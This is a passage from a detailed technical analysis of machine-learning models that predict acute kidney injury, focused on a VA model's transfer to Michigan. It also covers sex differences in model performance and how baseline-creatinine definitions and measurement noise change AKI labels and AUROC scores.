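For any AKI, the error was 0.20 percentage points at the VA and 0.63 in Michigan. For stage 2 or worse, it rose from 0.05 to 0.59. Because the events are rare, even errors this small can be large relative to the true rate. In Michigan, 0.86% of intervals were followed by stage 2 or worse, so if the model overestimated risk in all ten groups, its average prediction was about 1.45%, or 1.7 times the true rate. For dialysis, the error was 0.16 points on a rate of 0.08%, so by the same reasoning the average prediction would be about three times the true rate. Cao reports that the model generally overestimated risk in Michigan at every stage.

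The rates of AKI in the two groups suggest a reason, although this is an inference that Cao doesn't make. New AKI was more common per stay in Michigan, at 16.1% against 10.4%, yet only 10% of Michigan's six-hour intervals carried an AKI label, compared with 22% at the VA. This is possible because many veterans already had AKI when they arrived. The team's counts imply a rate of about 10%, compared with 0.4% of Michigan stays, and each of those veterans could add AKI intervals from the first day. A model trained on data with so many AKI intervals would tend to predict AKI often elsewhere too.

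A difference of 10% versus 0.4% is hard to attribute to the patients alone. It may partly reflect how quickly each record system supplied a first creatinine result, or how often an earlier outpatient result was available for comparison.

However, something besides the overall frequency of AKI must have raised the model's predictions in Michigan. The model received each patient's current AKI stage as an input, so it could learn to make different predictions for patients with and without AKI. Among patients who didn't yet have AKI, the chance of developing it within 48 hours was about the same in both places. Their chance of developing stage 2 or worse was twice as high in Michigan, which on its own should have made the model's predictions too low.

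### Ten more trees

The team then updated the model with Michigan data. Boosted trees lend themselves to this, because the score is a running sum:

new score = sum of the 160 original trees + sum of the new trees.

The original trees stay unchanged, and the new ones correct their errors on Michigan patients. The software fits one tree per outcome class at each step, so "160 trees" means 160 for each of the five classes. The team trained on 33,077 Michigan stays and used another 33,034 to decide when to stop. Training stopped after ten trees.

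The thesis chapter on urine output includes the comparison missing from the 2022 study. Cao trained boosted trees from scratch on the same Michigan stays, using nearly the same inputs and none of the veterans' records.

| Outcome in Michigan | Unchanged | Ten trees added | Trained only on Michigan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any AKI | 0.847 | 0.852 | 0.863 |
| Stage 2 or worse | 0.655 | 0.818 | 0.894 |
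| Stage 3 or worse | 0.798 | 0.872 | 0.941 |
| Dialysis | 0.956 | 0.935 | 0.963 |

Ten trees closed about two thirds of the gap between the unchanged model and the local one for stage 2 or worse, and about half for stage 3 or worse. That is a surprising gain from so few trees, and the model's design may partly explain it. The risk of stage 2 or worse is the sum of three of five competing probabilities, so a shift in the balance between the stages can change how patients are ranked. The original model may have ranked Michigan patients badly because it weighted the stages wrongly for them, which is quicker to correct than missing information about kidneys.

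Calibration also improved, but less. The error for stage 2 or worse fell from 0.59 to 0.37 percentage points, which was still seven times the VA figure. Michigan would therefore have needed to recalibrate the updated model before using its risks as probabilities.

The AUROC for predicting dialysis fell from 0.956 to 0.935. Patients newly needed dialysis in only 388 of the 165,359 Michigan stays, so the training portion probably contained about 80 of those stays. New trees fitted to so few cases can easily pick up chance patterns and worsen a ranking that was already good. A hospital that updates a model this way should check each outcome separately, because an average would hide such a loss.

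The local model outperformed the veterans' model on every outcome, even though it was trained on 33,077 stays and the veterans' model on 178,453 patients. This is the clearest evidence in the study for refitting. But the local data would have included about 1,300 stays in which a patient newly reached stage 2 or worse, many times what a small community hospital sees in a year. The team didn't test smaller Michigan samples to find the size below which the veterans' model with a few added trees would beat a local one, which a small hospital would want to know. A local model with 273 inputs, which summarised the previous 48 hours as a single block, did about as well as the one with 1,393.

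The team may also have stopped training the ten-tree model too early. Its stopping rule used the total error over all five outcomes, and about 90% of Michigan intervals had no AKI, so more trees could have improved the prediction of severe AKI while barely changing that total. If so, the gap between the updated model and the local one reflects the stopping rule more than the updating method. Cao told Piatek that updating is a workaround for places that lack the time, resources or expertise to build their own model, which is a weaker claim than saying it gives the best result.

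The update also made the model perform slightly worse at the VA. When the team ran the updated 170-tree model on veterans, its AUROC fell from 0.774 to 0.759 for stage 2 or worse, from 0.834 to 0.823 for stage 3 or worse, and from 0.950 to 0.936 for dialysis. Adapting a shared model this way can therefore improve it slightly for a hospital's own patients while making it slightly worse for patients elsewhere.

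The veterans' model was trained on data from 118 hospitals, far more than the 23 in Cao's heart-surgery network, yet it did poorly at ranking Michigan patients by their risk of stage 2 or worse. This result gives little support to the case for training on many hospitals. However, all 118 belong to one organisation and treat mostly older men, so their number is a poor measure of their variety.

### Results for women and men

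The study began with a concern that the model might work less well for women, since DeepMind's paper had reported that its network caught 44.8% of AKI episodes in women and 56.0% in men. The rebuilt model's results were more mixed. The table shows its AUROC before the update.

| Outcome | VA women | VA men | Michigan women | Michigan men |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any AKI | 0.794 | 0.819 | 0.848 | 0.844 |
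| Stage 2 or worse | 0.764 | 0.775 | 0.650 | 0.662 |
| Stage 3 or worse | 0.711 | 0.839 | 0.763 | 0.827 |
| Dialysis | 0.893 | 0.954 | 0.956 | 0.955 |

Piatek and Fierce Biotech both summarise the finding as worse performance in women, which is accurate for stage 3 or worse AKI at both the VA and Michigan, and for dialysis at the VA. In Michigan, the model ranked patients by risk slightly better among women than among men for any AKI, and equally well for dialysis. For stage 2 or worse, the gap between women and men is about 0.01 in both places.

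Calibration also differed by sex, though less consistently than the study's text suggests. Among veterans, the error for any AKI was 0.43 percentage points for women and 0.21 for men, and the model overestimated women's risk. Veteran women developed new AKI in 6.0% of stays and men in 10.7%, so a model fitted almost entirely to men would tend to make this mistake, although sex was one of its inputs. According to the text, the overestimation in Michigan was worse for women, but the errors for any AKI in the thesis's calibration table are nearly equal, at 0.67 for women and 0.64 for men. The error was clearly larger for women for AKI of stage 3 or worse, at 0.16 against 0.10, and larger for men for dialysis. But because women have lower rates of AKI, the same error in percentage points is a larger share of their true risk.

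Training on Michigan data, in which half of the patients were women, narrowed the AUROC gap between men and women at Michigan but widened it at the VA. The obvious explanation for the gap was that the model had seen too few women, and the team reasoned that the Michigan data should correct this. In the whole VA group, 94 women newly reached stage 3 or worse, compared with 2,150 men. At Michigan, the gap for stage 3 or worse fell from 0.064 to 0.030. At the VA, the AUROC fell from 0.711 to 0.691 for women and from 0.839 to 0.828 for men, so the gap grew from 0.128 to 0.138.

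Cao concludes that the small number of women in training can't fully explain the gap, but the evidence for this is weaker than it first appears. Ten trees fitted to Michigan patients could help veteran women only if AKI develops similarly in the records of both groups. Their failure to help shows that Michigan's women were a poor substitute for veteran women, but more veteran women in the training data might still have closed the gap. The gap also grew by only 0.01, much less than the uncertainty in either figure for women, and for dialysis the gap at the VA narrowed from 0.061 to 0.046.

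### Michigan women who resembled veterans

The team next asked whether the model did badly on veteran women because they differed from the women at Michigan. The veterans were three years older on average, and 59% were white, compared with 81% at Michigan. Heart failure affected 6.5% of them, compared with 23% at Michigan. If such differences made the veterans' kidney injuries harder to predict, the model should do equally badly on Michigan women with the same characteristics.

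Security rules kept the two sets of records in separate computing systems, so the team couldn't pair individual women. They used a tilted bootstrap instead. This method gives every Michigan woman in the test set her own probability of selection and sets those probabilities so that the selected group has the desired averages. It then draws at random, and the same woman can appear more than once. The team drew 3,119 women, the number in the VA test set, and matched four averages:

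| Characteristic | VA women | All Michigan women | Matched Michigan women |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean age | 58.4 | 55.2 | 58.8 |
| White | 58.8% | 81.4% | 58.2% |
| Baseline eGFR below 30 | 2.0% | 3.1% | 1.9% |
| Heart failure | 6.5% | 23.2% | 6.1% |

They then compared the updated model's AUROC in the three groups.

| Outcome | VA women | All Michigan women | Matched Michigan women |
|---|---|---|---|
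| Any AKI | 0.789 | 0.854 | 0.840 |
| Stage 2 or worse | 0.743 | 0.814 | 0.798 |
| Stage 3 or worse | 0.691 | 0.855 | 0.856 |
| Dialysis | 0.893 | 0.940 | 0.977 |

Matching on the four characteristics moved the Michigan figures about a fifth of the way towards the VA figures for any AKI and for stage 2 or worse. It made no difference for stage 3 or worse, where the gap is largest. This suggests that the four characteristics explain a small part of the gap at the milder stages and none of it at stage 3 or worse.

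The match was rough, however. It equalized the average age but not the spread, which was wider in Michigan (a standard deviation of 18 years, against 15 at the VA). The third characteristic, which the study calls chronic kidney disease, includes only women with an eGFR below 30, about one in fifty. The usual threshold is 60, so the matching did not account for anyone with an eGFR between 30 and 60. The study again identified heart failure from the previous year's records at the VA but from the current stay in Michigan, so matching the percentages may have produced a Michigan group with less heart disease than the veterans. The team also did not match on the reason for admission, surgery or length of stay, any of which could change how predictable an injury is.

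### Care practices or too few cases

Cao and colleagues think care practices are the more likely explanation. If VA staff order tests for women less often than for men, or at different points in the illness, their records would contain less warning of an injury, and a model would perform worse on them wherever it was trained. The matched comparison fits this reading because it keeps patients' characteristics roughly equal and changes the place of care. But the study did not directly measure care, such as how often VA staff tested women's and men's creatinine. The team arrived at care practices by setting aside two other explanations, neither of which is fully excluded.

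The team also acknowledges that the small number of events among VA women could have distorted the measurement, but this limitation deserves more weight than they give it. The figure of 0.691 for stage 3 or worse rests on 88 six-hour intervals that were followed by the outcome, and one injury can account for up to eight consecutive intervals. Since 94 women in the whole VA group reached stage 3 or worse, the test set, a fifth of the patients, probably contained about 20 of them.

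The published confidence interval for that AUROC, 0.632 to 0.750, treats every time interval as independent. A standard approximation based on 20 independent cases gives roughly 0.56 to 0.82. For the model before the update, it gives about 0.58 to 0.84, with an upper end about equal to the men's figure of 0.839. A sex gap in performance at the VA is still more likely than not, since the model performed worse for women than for men on all four outcomes, but the gap could be anywhere from trivial to very large.

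The evidence for a difference between veteran women and matched Michigan women is somewhat stronger. Even the wider range for veteran women, 0.56 to 0.82, is below the Michigan figure of 0.856. However, the Michigan figure is also uncertain, and the resampling can count the same woman several times. It is reasonable to believe that the model predicted severe AKI less well in veteran women than in similar Michigan women, but the size of the difference is much less reliable.

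Research in intensive care suggests that sex itself may not be the obstacle. In *An empirical study on KDIGO-defined acute kidney injury prediction*, Lyu, Fan and colleagues (2024) used 52,356 intensive-care admissions from Switzerland to train boosted trees and a recurrent network with DeepMind's architecture on one sex and test them on the other. After correcting for the different rates of AKI in men and women, they found that both kinds of model transferred well between the sexes. Hourani and colleagues likewise found an AUROC of about 0.82 to 0.84 for both women and men in intensive care.

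These results make it unlikely that kidney injury looks so different in women that a model trained on men must fail. They also fit Cao's explanation, because intensive-care staff monitor everyone closely and have less room to treat women and men differently. But Lyu and colleagues predicted AKI of any stage and included the urine-output criterion, which raised the share of patients with AKI from about one in six to about one in two. Most of their cases would therefore not have counted in the VA study, where the sex gap was largest for the most severe injuries.

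More records from the VA could largely settle the matter. The team used one year of admissions, and five years at the same rate would include about 470 women who newly reached stage 3 or worse. That would leave several hundred for training and nearly a hundred for testing. If the gap persisted, the VA could compare how often its staff tested women and men before an injury. Fierce Biotech reported that after the study appeared, the VA said only that it was still studying various approaches before deciding whether any of the models was suitable for use.

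## What a different baseline kidney function does to the label and the score

Most differences between two hospitals' patients, such as age or heart disease, affect a model only through its inputs. Baseline kidney function also affects which patients count as having AKI, because the KDIGO criteria compare each creatinine result with the patient's baseline. *Hospital-acquired acute kidney injury* (Broce, Price and colleagues, 2011) points out that the rises in creatinine that define AKI do not depend on how well the kidneys worked beforehand. Two hospitals could therefore see the same amount of new kidney damage but record different numbers of cases, and a model could get different scores at the two even if it ranked patients equally well at both.

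### The same rise at different baselines

Once creatinine has settled at a new level, filtration is inversely proportional to it. If creatinine goes from b to c, the kidneys have lost a share of their filtration equal to

1 − b ÷ c.

A creatinine rise of 0.3 mg/dL from a baseline of 0.6 means the kidneys have lost a third of their filtration. From a baseline of 2.0, the same rise is a 15% increase and means a 13% loss of filtration. Either rise is stage 1 AKI if it happens within 48 hours. The table gives the creatinine level at which each stage begins for six baselines.

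| Baseline (mg/dL) | AKI begins | Filtration lost by then | Stage 2 begins | Stage 3 begins | Filtration lost by stage 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.6 | 33% | 0.8 | 1.2 | 67% |
| 0.8 | 1.1 | 27% | 1.6 | 2.4 | 67% |
| 1.5 | 1.8 | 17% | 3.0 | 4.0 | 63% |
| 2.0 | 2.3 | 13% | never | 4.0 | 50% |
| 3.0 | 3.3 | 9% | never | 4.0 | 25% |
| 3.8 | 4.1 | 7% | never | 4.1 | 7% |

A patient with a baseline creatinine of 2.0 skips stage 2, because doubling takes creatinine to 4.0, which is already stage 3. At a baseline of 3.8, even the smallest rise that counts as AKI is stage 3. A thin patient with a baseline of 0.4 reaches stage 3 at 1.2, which many laboratories would report as normal for a man.

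These differences matter for the severe outcomes that developers usually prefer to predict. "Stage 2 or worse" means a doubling of creatinine for anyone with a baseline up to 2.0, but a rise of only a third for someone with a baseline of 3.0. A model can learn this if it receives the baseline as an input and has trained on enough patients with poor kidney function. If it has trained on few such patients, it will apply to them what it learned from patients whose creatinine had to double.

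Some researchers also have to decide how to label patients whose creatinine is always above 4.0. *Association Between Blood Pressure Variability and Acute Kidney Injury*, a study of patients who had a heart valve replaced, counts a level of 4.0 as stage 3 only if creatinine has also risen by 0.3 within 48 hours or by half within seven days. Without this check, a hospital would record a severe new injury every time a patient with constantly high creatinine had a blood test.

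### False rises

Creatinine results vary even when the kidneys are stable. Suppose they vary by 5% around the true level, because of ordinary changes in the body and small laboratory errors. The difference between two results then has a standard deviation of

√2 × 0.05 × true level.

If a patient's true creatinine stays at 2.0 mg/dL, the difference between two results has a standard deviation of 0.14 mg/dL, so the second result will be at least 0.3 mg/dL higher than the first about 1.7% of the time. The chance is about 8% at 3.0 and less than one in a million at 0.8. Repeated testing adds to the risk because four results within 48 hours form six pairs. For a patient at 2.0, the chance that at least one pair shows a false rise is between 7 and 10%.

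In *False-Positive Rate of AKI Using Consensus Creatinine-Based Criteria*, Lin, Fernandez and colleagues (2015) measured how often patients with stable creatinine are labeled as having AKI. They used the spread of creatinine levels from 2,267 hospital patients with AKI to simulate patients whose true creatinine never changed. After four blood draws, 8.0% of these simulated patients met the KDIGO creatinine criteria. The rate was 30.5% among those with a true creatinine of 1.5 or more and 2.0% among the rest. Four draws is realistic, since three quarters of the real patients had that many within some 48-hour period.

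Patients with a creatinine of 1.5 or more made up 21% of that group. If the same two rates held at other hospitals, about 4.9% of stable patients would get a false diagnosis at a hospital where these patients made up 10%, and 13.4% would at a hospital where they made up 40%. The second hospital would appear to have many more cases of mild AKI, even though neither had made a mistake.

Laboratory equipment adds to the difference. *AACC Guidance Document on Laboratory Investigation of Acute Kidney Injury* (El-Khoury, Hoenig and colleagues, 2021) puts the natural variation in a healthy person's creatinine at about 4.5%. Good laboratory methods add 1 to 3%, but bedside devices vary by 3.6 to 12.9%. With a device that varies by 10%, a stable patient with a true creatinine of 1.0 has about a 2.7% chance of a false 0.3 rise between two tests. That is higher than the chance for a stable patient at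 2.0 whose laboratory uses a precise method.

El-Khoury and colleagues calculate the smallest change that is unlikely to be chance as

change (%) = √2 × 2.33 × √(a² + w²),

where a is the variation of the laboratory method, w is the variation within the person, and 2.33 corresponds to 99% confidence that a rise is real. With a at 2% and w at 4.5%, the answer is 16%. They round this up and propose a new rule, a rise of 0.20 mg/dL for baselines below 1.0 and 20% for baselines above it. The proposal matches the KDIGO threshold at a baseline of 1.5, is more sensitive below that and stricter above it. For the patient at 2.0, it would cut the chance of a false rise between two tests from 1.7% to about 0.2%. The main supporting evidence is a study of 14,912 adults in which changes of this size within a day were associated with a higher risk of death.

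AACC's later article, *Is the current definition of acute kidney injury effective*, objects that KDIGO set its threshold by consensus, with no laboratory experts in the group. In defense of the criteria, *The Use of Kidney Disease Improving Global Outcomes AKI Definitions* cites studies from many countries that link creatinine rises as small as 0.3 mg/dL to more deaths in hospital and longer stays. Both sides can be right, because a rise of 0.3 mg/dL can signal real risk on average and still be mostly noise in patients with CKD. Sicker patients also have more blood tests, and so more chances of a false rise, which could explain part of the link with deaths.

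When the baseline is low, a small change in creatinine can count as a 50% rise. On a general ward, for example, creatinine may drop from 0.6 to 0.4 mg/dL after a few days in bed and then return to 0.6. *Machine Learning to Assist in Managing Acute Kidney Injury in General Wards* (2025), a South Korean study, tested a stricter label that required a rise of at least 0.3 mg/dL in every case and ignored a baseline that was 0.3 or more below the patient's other results. At the hospital used for external validation, this cut the number of AKI cases from 5,407 to 2,898. Of the 2,509 patients who lost the label, 2,242 had a baseline below 0.6.

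Most of the patients who lost the label seem to have been at low risk. Among those the team could follow, 2.4% still had raised creatinine a week later, compared with 14.4% of those who kept the label. But among patients followed for more than 30 days, the old rule found 452 more cases than the stricter one, including 35 with a poor outcome. A hospital that uses the ordinary KDIGO criteria could therefore record almost twice as many cases as one that uses this version, even if their patients were the same.

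### Four baselines for one patient

The KDIGO criteria require a baseline creatinine, and hospitals often have several candidate values or none. Suppose a 70-year-old woman with CKD has had outpatient creatinine results of 1.4, 1.5 and 1.6 mg/dL in the past year. She arrives dehydrated with a creatinine of 2.5. With fluids, it falls steadily to 1.2 on the sixth day, below her usual level because she has been eating little and losing muscle. A researcher could choose any of four baselines for her.

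| Method | Baseline (mg/dL) | 2.5 as a multiple of baseline | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| First result on admission | 2.5 | 1.0 | No AKI |
| Mean outpatient result over a year | 1.5 | 1.7 | Stage 1 |
| Lowest result during the stay | 1.2 | 2.1 | Stage 2 |
| Back-calculated from an assumed eGFR of 75 | 0.8 | 3.1 | Stage 3 |

The last method is for patients with no earlier results. It assumes that the patient used to have an eGFR of 75, then works backwards from her age and sex to the creatinine that would produce it. An older formula known as the MDRD equation gives

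baseline = (75 ÷ (186 × age^−0.203 × 0.742 if female))^−0.887,

or 0.80 for this woman. The assumption is reasonable for someone with healthy kidneys, but her usual eGFR is about 37, so the method treats her chronic disease as a sudden severe injury.

Each choice of baseline also trains the model differently. With the admission value, the woman is labeled as never developing AKI, even though she arrived with an injury. With the outpatient mean, she already has AKI on arrival, so a developer who wants to predict only new cases will exclude her. The lowest result of the stay is not available until day six, so software cannot use it to label her on day one. Developers can use labels based on it for training, but ward staff cannot use them to check the model's alerts in real time.

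Using the admission value as the baseline can also create an AKI case. If the same woman had arrived with a creatinine of 1.2 after weeks of poor eating at home and returned to her usual 1.5 within two days, she would have stage 1 AKI by the 0.3 rule, even though her creatinine would not have risen above her outpatient mean.

El-Khoury and colleagues describe a study by Siew and colleagues in which kidney specialists judged patients' true baselines from their records. The mean outpatient result from the year before admission came closest to their judgments. Since 2014, laboratories in Britain's National Health Service have had to issue automatic AKI alerts using an algorithm that compares each new creatinine result with two baselines, the lowest result from the past seven days and the median from the 8 to 365 days before. It sends an alert if the new result is at least about 1.5 times either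 baseline. If the patient has no results from the past year, the algorithm can flag only that creatinine is high, and a doctor has to work out whether the cause is AKI or CKD.

The alerts also led to more frequent blood tests. After a stage 1 alert in primary care, the typical wait for a repeat test fell from 55 days to 5. More frequent testing finds more real injuries, but it also gives more opportunities for the false rises that Lin and colleagues simulated. Introducing alerts can therefore change the AKI rate that a model has to predict.

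### How far the rate moves

Studies that apply several baselines to the same patients find large differences in AKI rates. *A Critical Reassessment of the Kidney Risk Caused by Tetrastarch Products*, a review of a fluid treatment, includes one group of patients in which the AKI rate was 25.5% with the latest outpatient result as the baseline, 38.3% with a baseline back-calculated from eGFR, 35.9% with the lowest inpatient result and 13.7% with the admission value. The admission value gave roughly half the rate of the outpatient baseline, and *Real-world Health Data and Precision for the Diagnosis of Acute Kidney Injury* attributes such reductions mainly to patients who arrive with AKI and then improve, like the woman in the example. This may help explain why AKI on arrival seemed so much more common among veterans than in Michigan.

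*Ambiguous definitions for baseline serum creatinine affect acute kidney diagnosis* (Niemantsverdriet, Khairoun and colleagues, 2021) compared four ways of setting baseline creatinine from earlier results, using 47,373 emergency visits in Utrecht. AKI was present at 5.9% of visits with the mean as baseline, 6.2% with the most recent result, 6.6% with the median and 16.2% with the lowest. When AKI was defined only by the ratio of creatinine to baseline, shortening the look-back period from a year to 45 days lowered the rate from 15.8% to 9.0% with the lowest result as baseline, but barely changed it with the other three methods. Part of that fall may reflect the smaller set of visits that had a recent enough result.

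A patient with more creatinine results on file is likely to have a lower minimum. When the minimum is used as the baseline, a health system that has followed its patients for years will therefore find more AKI than a hospital seeing them for the first time, even if the true rates are the same.

The choice of baseline is especially important in people with other serious illnesses. *Relevance of New Definitions to Incidence and Prognosis of Acute Kidney Injury* covers 4,733 hospital patients with cirrhosis, liver scarring that often comes with muscle loss and low creatinine. AKI affected 23% of them when the baseline was the first creatinine result in hospital and 43.8% when it was the lowest result from the previous three months. With the same change, stage 3 AKI rose from 7.3% to 13.9%. Michigan had more than twice the VA's rate of liver disease, so a comparison between the two would be sensitive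 to the choice of baseline.

Back-calculation works worst in patients with poor kidney function. In one group of intensive-care patients in *The definition and detection of acute kidney injury*, it performed no better than drawing a baseline at random from a typical distribution, and its errors were larger in patients with a higher true baseline creatinine. *The Japanese clinical practice guideline for acute kidney injury 2016* also lists back-calculation as prone to false positives, especially in CKD, and lists using the admission value as the baseline as prone to missing cases.

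However, the extra cases aren't all harmless. *The comparison of the commonly used surrogates for baseline renal function* used both methods to label 3,504 intensive-care patients. Back-calculation found 997 cases of AKI and the admission value found 571, with 425 found by both. Among patients who had AKI only by back-calculation, 12.1% died within 60 days, against 4.5% of those with AKI by neither method. After adjustment for other risks, their odds of death were 1.33 times as high (confidence interval 0.94 to 1.88). These patients were clearly sicker than average, but the study can't establish whether a new kidney injury was the reason.

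*Machine learning can accurately predict pre-admission baseline hemoglobin and creatinine* estimates the missing baseline from data collected in the first hours in intensive care. Its creatinine estimates were off by 0.32 to 0.42 mg/dL on average. They classified AKI better than the admission value did, but the typical error is larger than the 0.3 mg/dL rise that defines stage 1. *Machine Learning Models for Point-of-Care Diagnostics of Acute Kidney Injury* uses data from a hospital in Taipei to test models that diagnose AKI without any baseline. Among patients with a creatinine above 1.3 mg/dL, the models had AUROCs of 0.67 to 0.74, compared with 0.94 for a simple rule that checked for a 1.5-fold rise from baseline. The rule had an advantage because it is close to the definition of AKI, but the size of the gap indicates how much the diagnosis depends on the baseline.

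### No common method among the models

Developers haven't settled on one way to define baseline kidney function. Kamel Rahimi, Ghadimi and colleagues (2023), in *Machine learning clinical prediction models for acute kidney injury*, counted 18 definitions in 27 studies. *Systematic review of externally validated machine learning models* compares three models whose transfer results are among the best known, and each used a different baseline. Kim and colleagues used the lowest result from the two weeks before admission. If there was none, they used the lowest from 90 to 180 days before admission, and if that was also missing, the admission value. Churpek and colleagues started from the admission value and updated it during the stay. Song and colleagues preferred the latest result before admission. The three models' AUROCs therefore partly measure how well they predict different outcomes.

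Recent studies still define baseline kidney function in different ways. *Incidence, time trends and predictors of acute kidney injury*, a Stockholm study, used the median outpatient result from the previous year and applied the 48-hour rule to patients who had none. *A prealbumin-containing TyG–FPR–AISI composite for clinically significant early sepsis-associated acute kidney injury* used the latest stable result from 7 to 365 days before intensive care, or the first hospital result if there was none. KDIGO's draft guideline would set an order of preference for choosing a baseline, but hospitals would still differ in how many outpatient results they can see.

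### The 2021 equation and patients left out

The eGFR equation adopted in the United States after 2021 also affects a model's inputs. The 2009 version multiplied the result by 1.159 for Black patients, and the new one has no term for race. For a 60-year-old Black man with a creatinine of 1.4, eGFR falls from 63 to 58, and for a man of another race with the same age and creatinine it rises from 54 to 58. A model trained on the old values and given the new ones would receive inputs indicating worse kidney function for the Black man and better function for the other, although neither man's kidneys had changed.

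The change doesn't affect the KDIGO ratios, which use creatinine itself, but it can change a label when the baseline is back-calculated. For the woman in the example, the 2021 equation gives a baseline of 0.84 instead of 0.80, so her peak is 2.99 times her baseline and she moves from stage 3 to stage 2. If she is Black and the hospital used the MDRD equation with its race factor of 1.212, her baseline would be 0.95 and she would also be in stage 2. Removing that factor lowers a Black patient's assumed baseline and so makes an AKI label more likely.

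When developers exclude patients by eGFR, the choice of equation also determines who is in the study. The Korean ward team used the 2021 equation and excluded everyone whose first test gave an eGFR of 60 or less. That rule would exclude the Black man with a creatinine of 1.4, who would have stayed in the study under the older equation.

Developers have practical reasons for such exclusions. Dialysis lowers creatinine sharply, and its rise before the next session would look like a new injury every few days. An eGFR limit, often 15, removes most people on dialysis when the records don't identify them, and a creatinine limit of 4.0 removes those who would meet the stage 3 level without any change. The Korean team chose a much higher eGFR limit of 60 because it had no data on dialysis or transplants and wanted to predict unexpected injuries. *Admission-based predictors of in-hospital AKI in HFrEF*,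 a study of heart failure, kept patients with poor kidney function in its main analysis but repeated the analysis with only those whose eGFR was 60 or above, to limit the effect of small fluctuations in severe CKD.

Excluding these patients removes a large share of a hospital's work. In the Utrecht data, 3.4% of emergency visits were by patients with an eGFR below 15, 9.2% below 30 and 28.8% below 60. Some of these patients had a low eGFR only because they were acutely ill, so the share with CKD is smaller. The excluded patients are also the most likely to be harmed. *Development and Validation of a Model* (Del Carpio, Marco and colleagues, 2021), a Spanish study, found that the risk of stage 3 AKI rose steadily as baseline filtration fell. Unless a hospital blocks it, the software will still score patients like those left out of development, and nobody will know how accurate those scores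 are.

### Accuracy by starting creatinine

Churpek and colleagues provide the most direct evidence on whether transfer depends on starting creatinine. They tested their Chicago model in three bands of admission creatinine at each of the three health systems. The table gives the AUROC for stage 2 or worse within 48 hours.

| Admission creatinine (mg/dL) | Chicago | Loyola | NorthShore |
|---|---|---|---|
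| Below 1.0 | 0.84 | 0.81 | 0.83 |
| 1.0 to 1.9 | 0.88 | 0.86 | 0.88 |
| 2.0 to 2.9 | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.89 |

The model ranked patients best when their creatinine was already high, and it ranked these patients no worse at the outside hospitals. The largest drop in performance, 0.03 at Loyola, was among patients with the lowest creatinine. This appears to contradict the idea that transfer is hardest for patients with poor kidney function. Churpek and colleagues consider it a strength that the model works in patients with and without a raised creatinine.

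But a patient with a high creatinine on admission may not have a high baseline. The study excluded patients diagnosed with advanced CKD, which means an eGFR below 30. A 60-year-old man with a stable creatinine of 2.5 has an eGFR of about 29, so he would be excluded if a doctor had recorded the diagnosis. Many of the patients left in the top band probably had a better baseline and arrived with an injury in progress. A worsening injury is easier to predict than a new one, and a patient who starts at 2.5 needs only a 1.6-fold rise to count as stage 2 or worse.

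Song and colleagues also split their Kansas results by baseline creatinine and report that accuracy was fairly stable across the groups. That analysis was internal, so it does not show whether the model would lose more accuracy in one group than in another at a different hospital.

Del Carpio's team fitted a logistic regression to 165,893 ward patients at Vall d'Hebron hospital in Barcelona and applied it to 43,569 at a hospital in Lleida. The outcome was stage 3 AKI, and the baseline at both hospitals was the latest eGFR from the year before admission. The AUROC fell from 0.906 to 0.861, although the outcome was almost equally common in Barcelona (0.60%) and Lleida (0.62%). The mix of CKD stages differed significantly between the hospitals, but so did the rates of heart disease, liver disease and major surgery, and the team did not separate their effects.

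The equal rates don't prove that the label meant the same thing in both places. The study counted either a tripling of creatinine from baseline or a level of 4.0 or more as stage 3. A hospital with more advanced CKD patients would have more cases in which a small rise was enough to reach 4.0, so it could have the same rate with fewer large injuries.

### Models without creatinine

Some researchers retrain the model without creatinine, partly to check whether it has learned anything beyond detecting a rise in creatinine that has already begun. In Song's full Kansas model, a creatinine increase of more than 0.5 mg/dL multiplied the odds of stage 2 or worse by about 54, far more than any other input. The team then trained a version without creatinine or blood urea nitrogen, another waste product that builds up when filtration falls.

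| Outcome within 48 hours | AUROC with all inputs | AUROC without creatinine and urea nitrogen |
|---|---|---|
| Any AKI | 0.76 | 0.75 |
| Stage 2 or worse | 0.81 | 0.82 |
| Stage 3 | 0.87 | 0.85 |

The confidence intervals overlap in all three rows, so the model without creatinine predicted nearly as well from the rest of the Kansas records. It relied on vancomycin, a separate antibiotic combination, changes in blood pressure, age, body size, chest X-rays, bilirubin and the balance of salts in the blood.

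When a model without creatinine moves to a hospital with different baselines, baseline kidney function still affects the label. A patient who starts at a creatinine of 2.0 meets the 0.3 rule with only a 15% rise, and the model has to rely on diagnoses and drugs to identify such patients. It would probably underestimate risk for people with undiagnosed CKD. The replacement inputs can also be less portable. Vancomycin became more important in Song's reduced model, even though its drug code had failed to carry over to the other five systems.

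### A worse model or a changed label

When a model's score falls at a new hospital, the model may be ranking patients badly, or the labels may contain more errors. A simple calculation gives the size of the second effect. If a share f of the AKI labels are false, and the model gives those patients ordinary scores, the measured AUROC is

(1 − f) × true AUROC + f × 0.5.

Suppose a model's true AUROC is 0.85 at two hospitals, and 10% of patients at each have a real kidney injury. At the first hospital, 10% of patients have a creatinine of 1.5 or more, so by Lin's rates 4.9% of the stable patients get a false label. False labels then make up 30% of all injury labels, and the measured AUROC is 0.74. At the second hospital, where 40% of patients have a creatinine that high, false labels make up 55% and the measured AUROC is 0.66. The measured AUROC would therefore fall by 0.08 when the model moved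 from the first hospital to the second, even though its true AUROC is the same at both.

The AUROC would fall less if the model received creatinine as an input. It can learn that people with high creatinine are more likely to get the label, and its high-risk predictions for them would then count as correct when a false rise in creatinine triggers the label. However, the alerts would go to stable patients with CKD.

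Kamel Rahimi and colleagues have measured how much the choice of baseline alone can change a score. They used the same Boston intensive-care database throughout, and their models used data from the first day to predict AKI on the second or third. They labelled the patients with three baselines and trained a new set of models on each:

- The lowest result from the first day in intensive care gave an AKI rate of 21.0%.
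- The same first-day value, after back-calculation had been used to remove patients who already had AKI, gave 18.3%.
- The mean result from 180 to 7 days before intensive care, with back-calculation for patients who had none, gave 16.7%.

Boosted trees had an F1 score of 0.50 with the first label and 0.43 with the other two. F1 combines the share of alerts that are correct with the share of cases caught. It tends to be lower when the event is rarer, so some of that gap is expected.

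The team then looked at false alerts from the third model. One was for a patient with a creatinine of 1.3 and a real baseline of 1.09, who had not met the KDIGO criteria. In response, the team changed the baseline to include results from the last seven days before intensive care. The AUROC rose from 0.76 to 0.85, the share of alerts that were correct rose from 37% to 54%, and the share of cases caught rose from 53% to 63%. The AKI rate hardly changed, at 17.3%.

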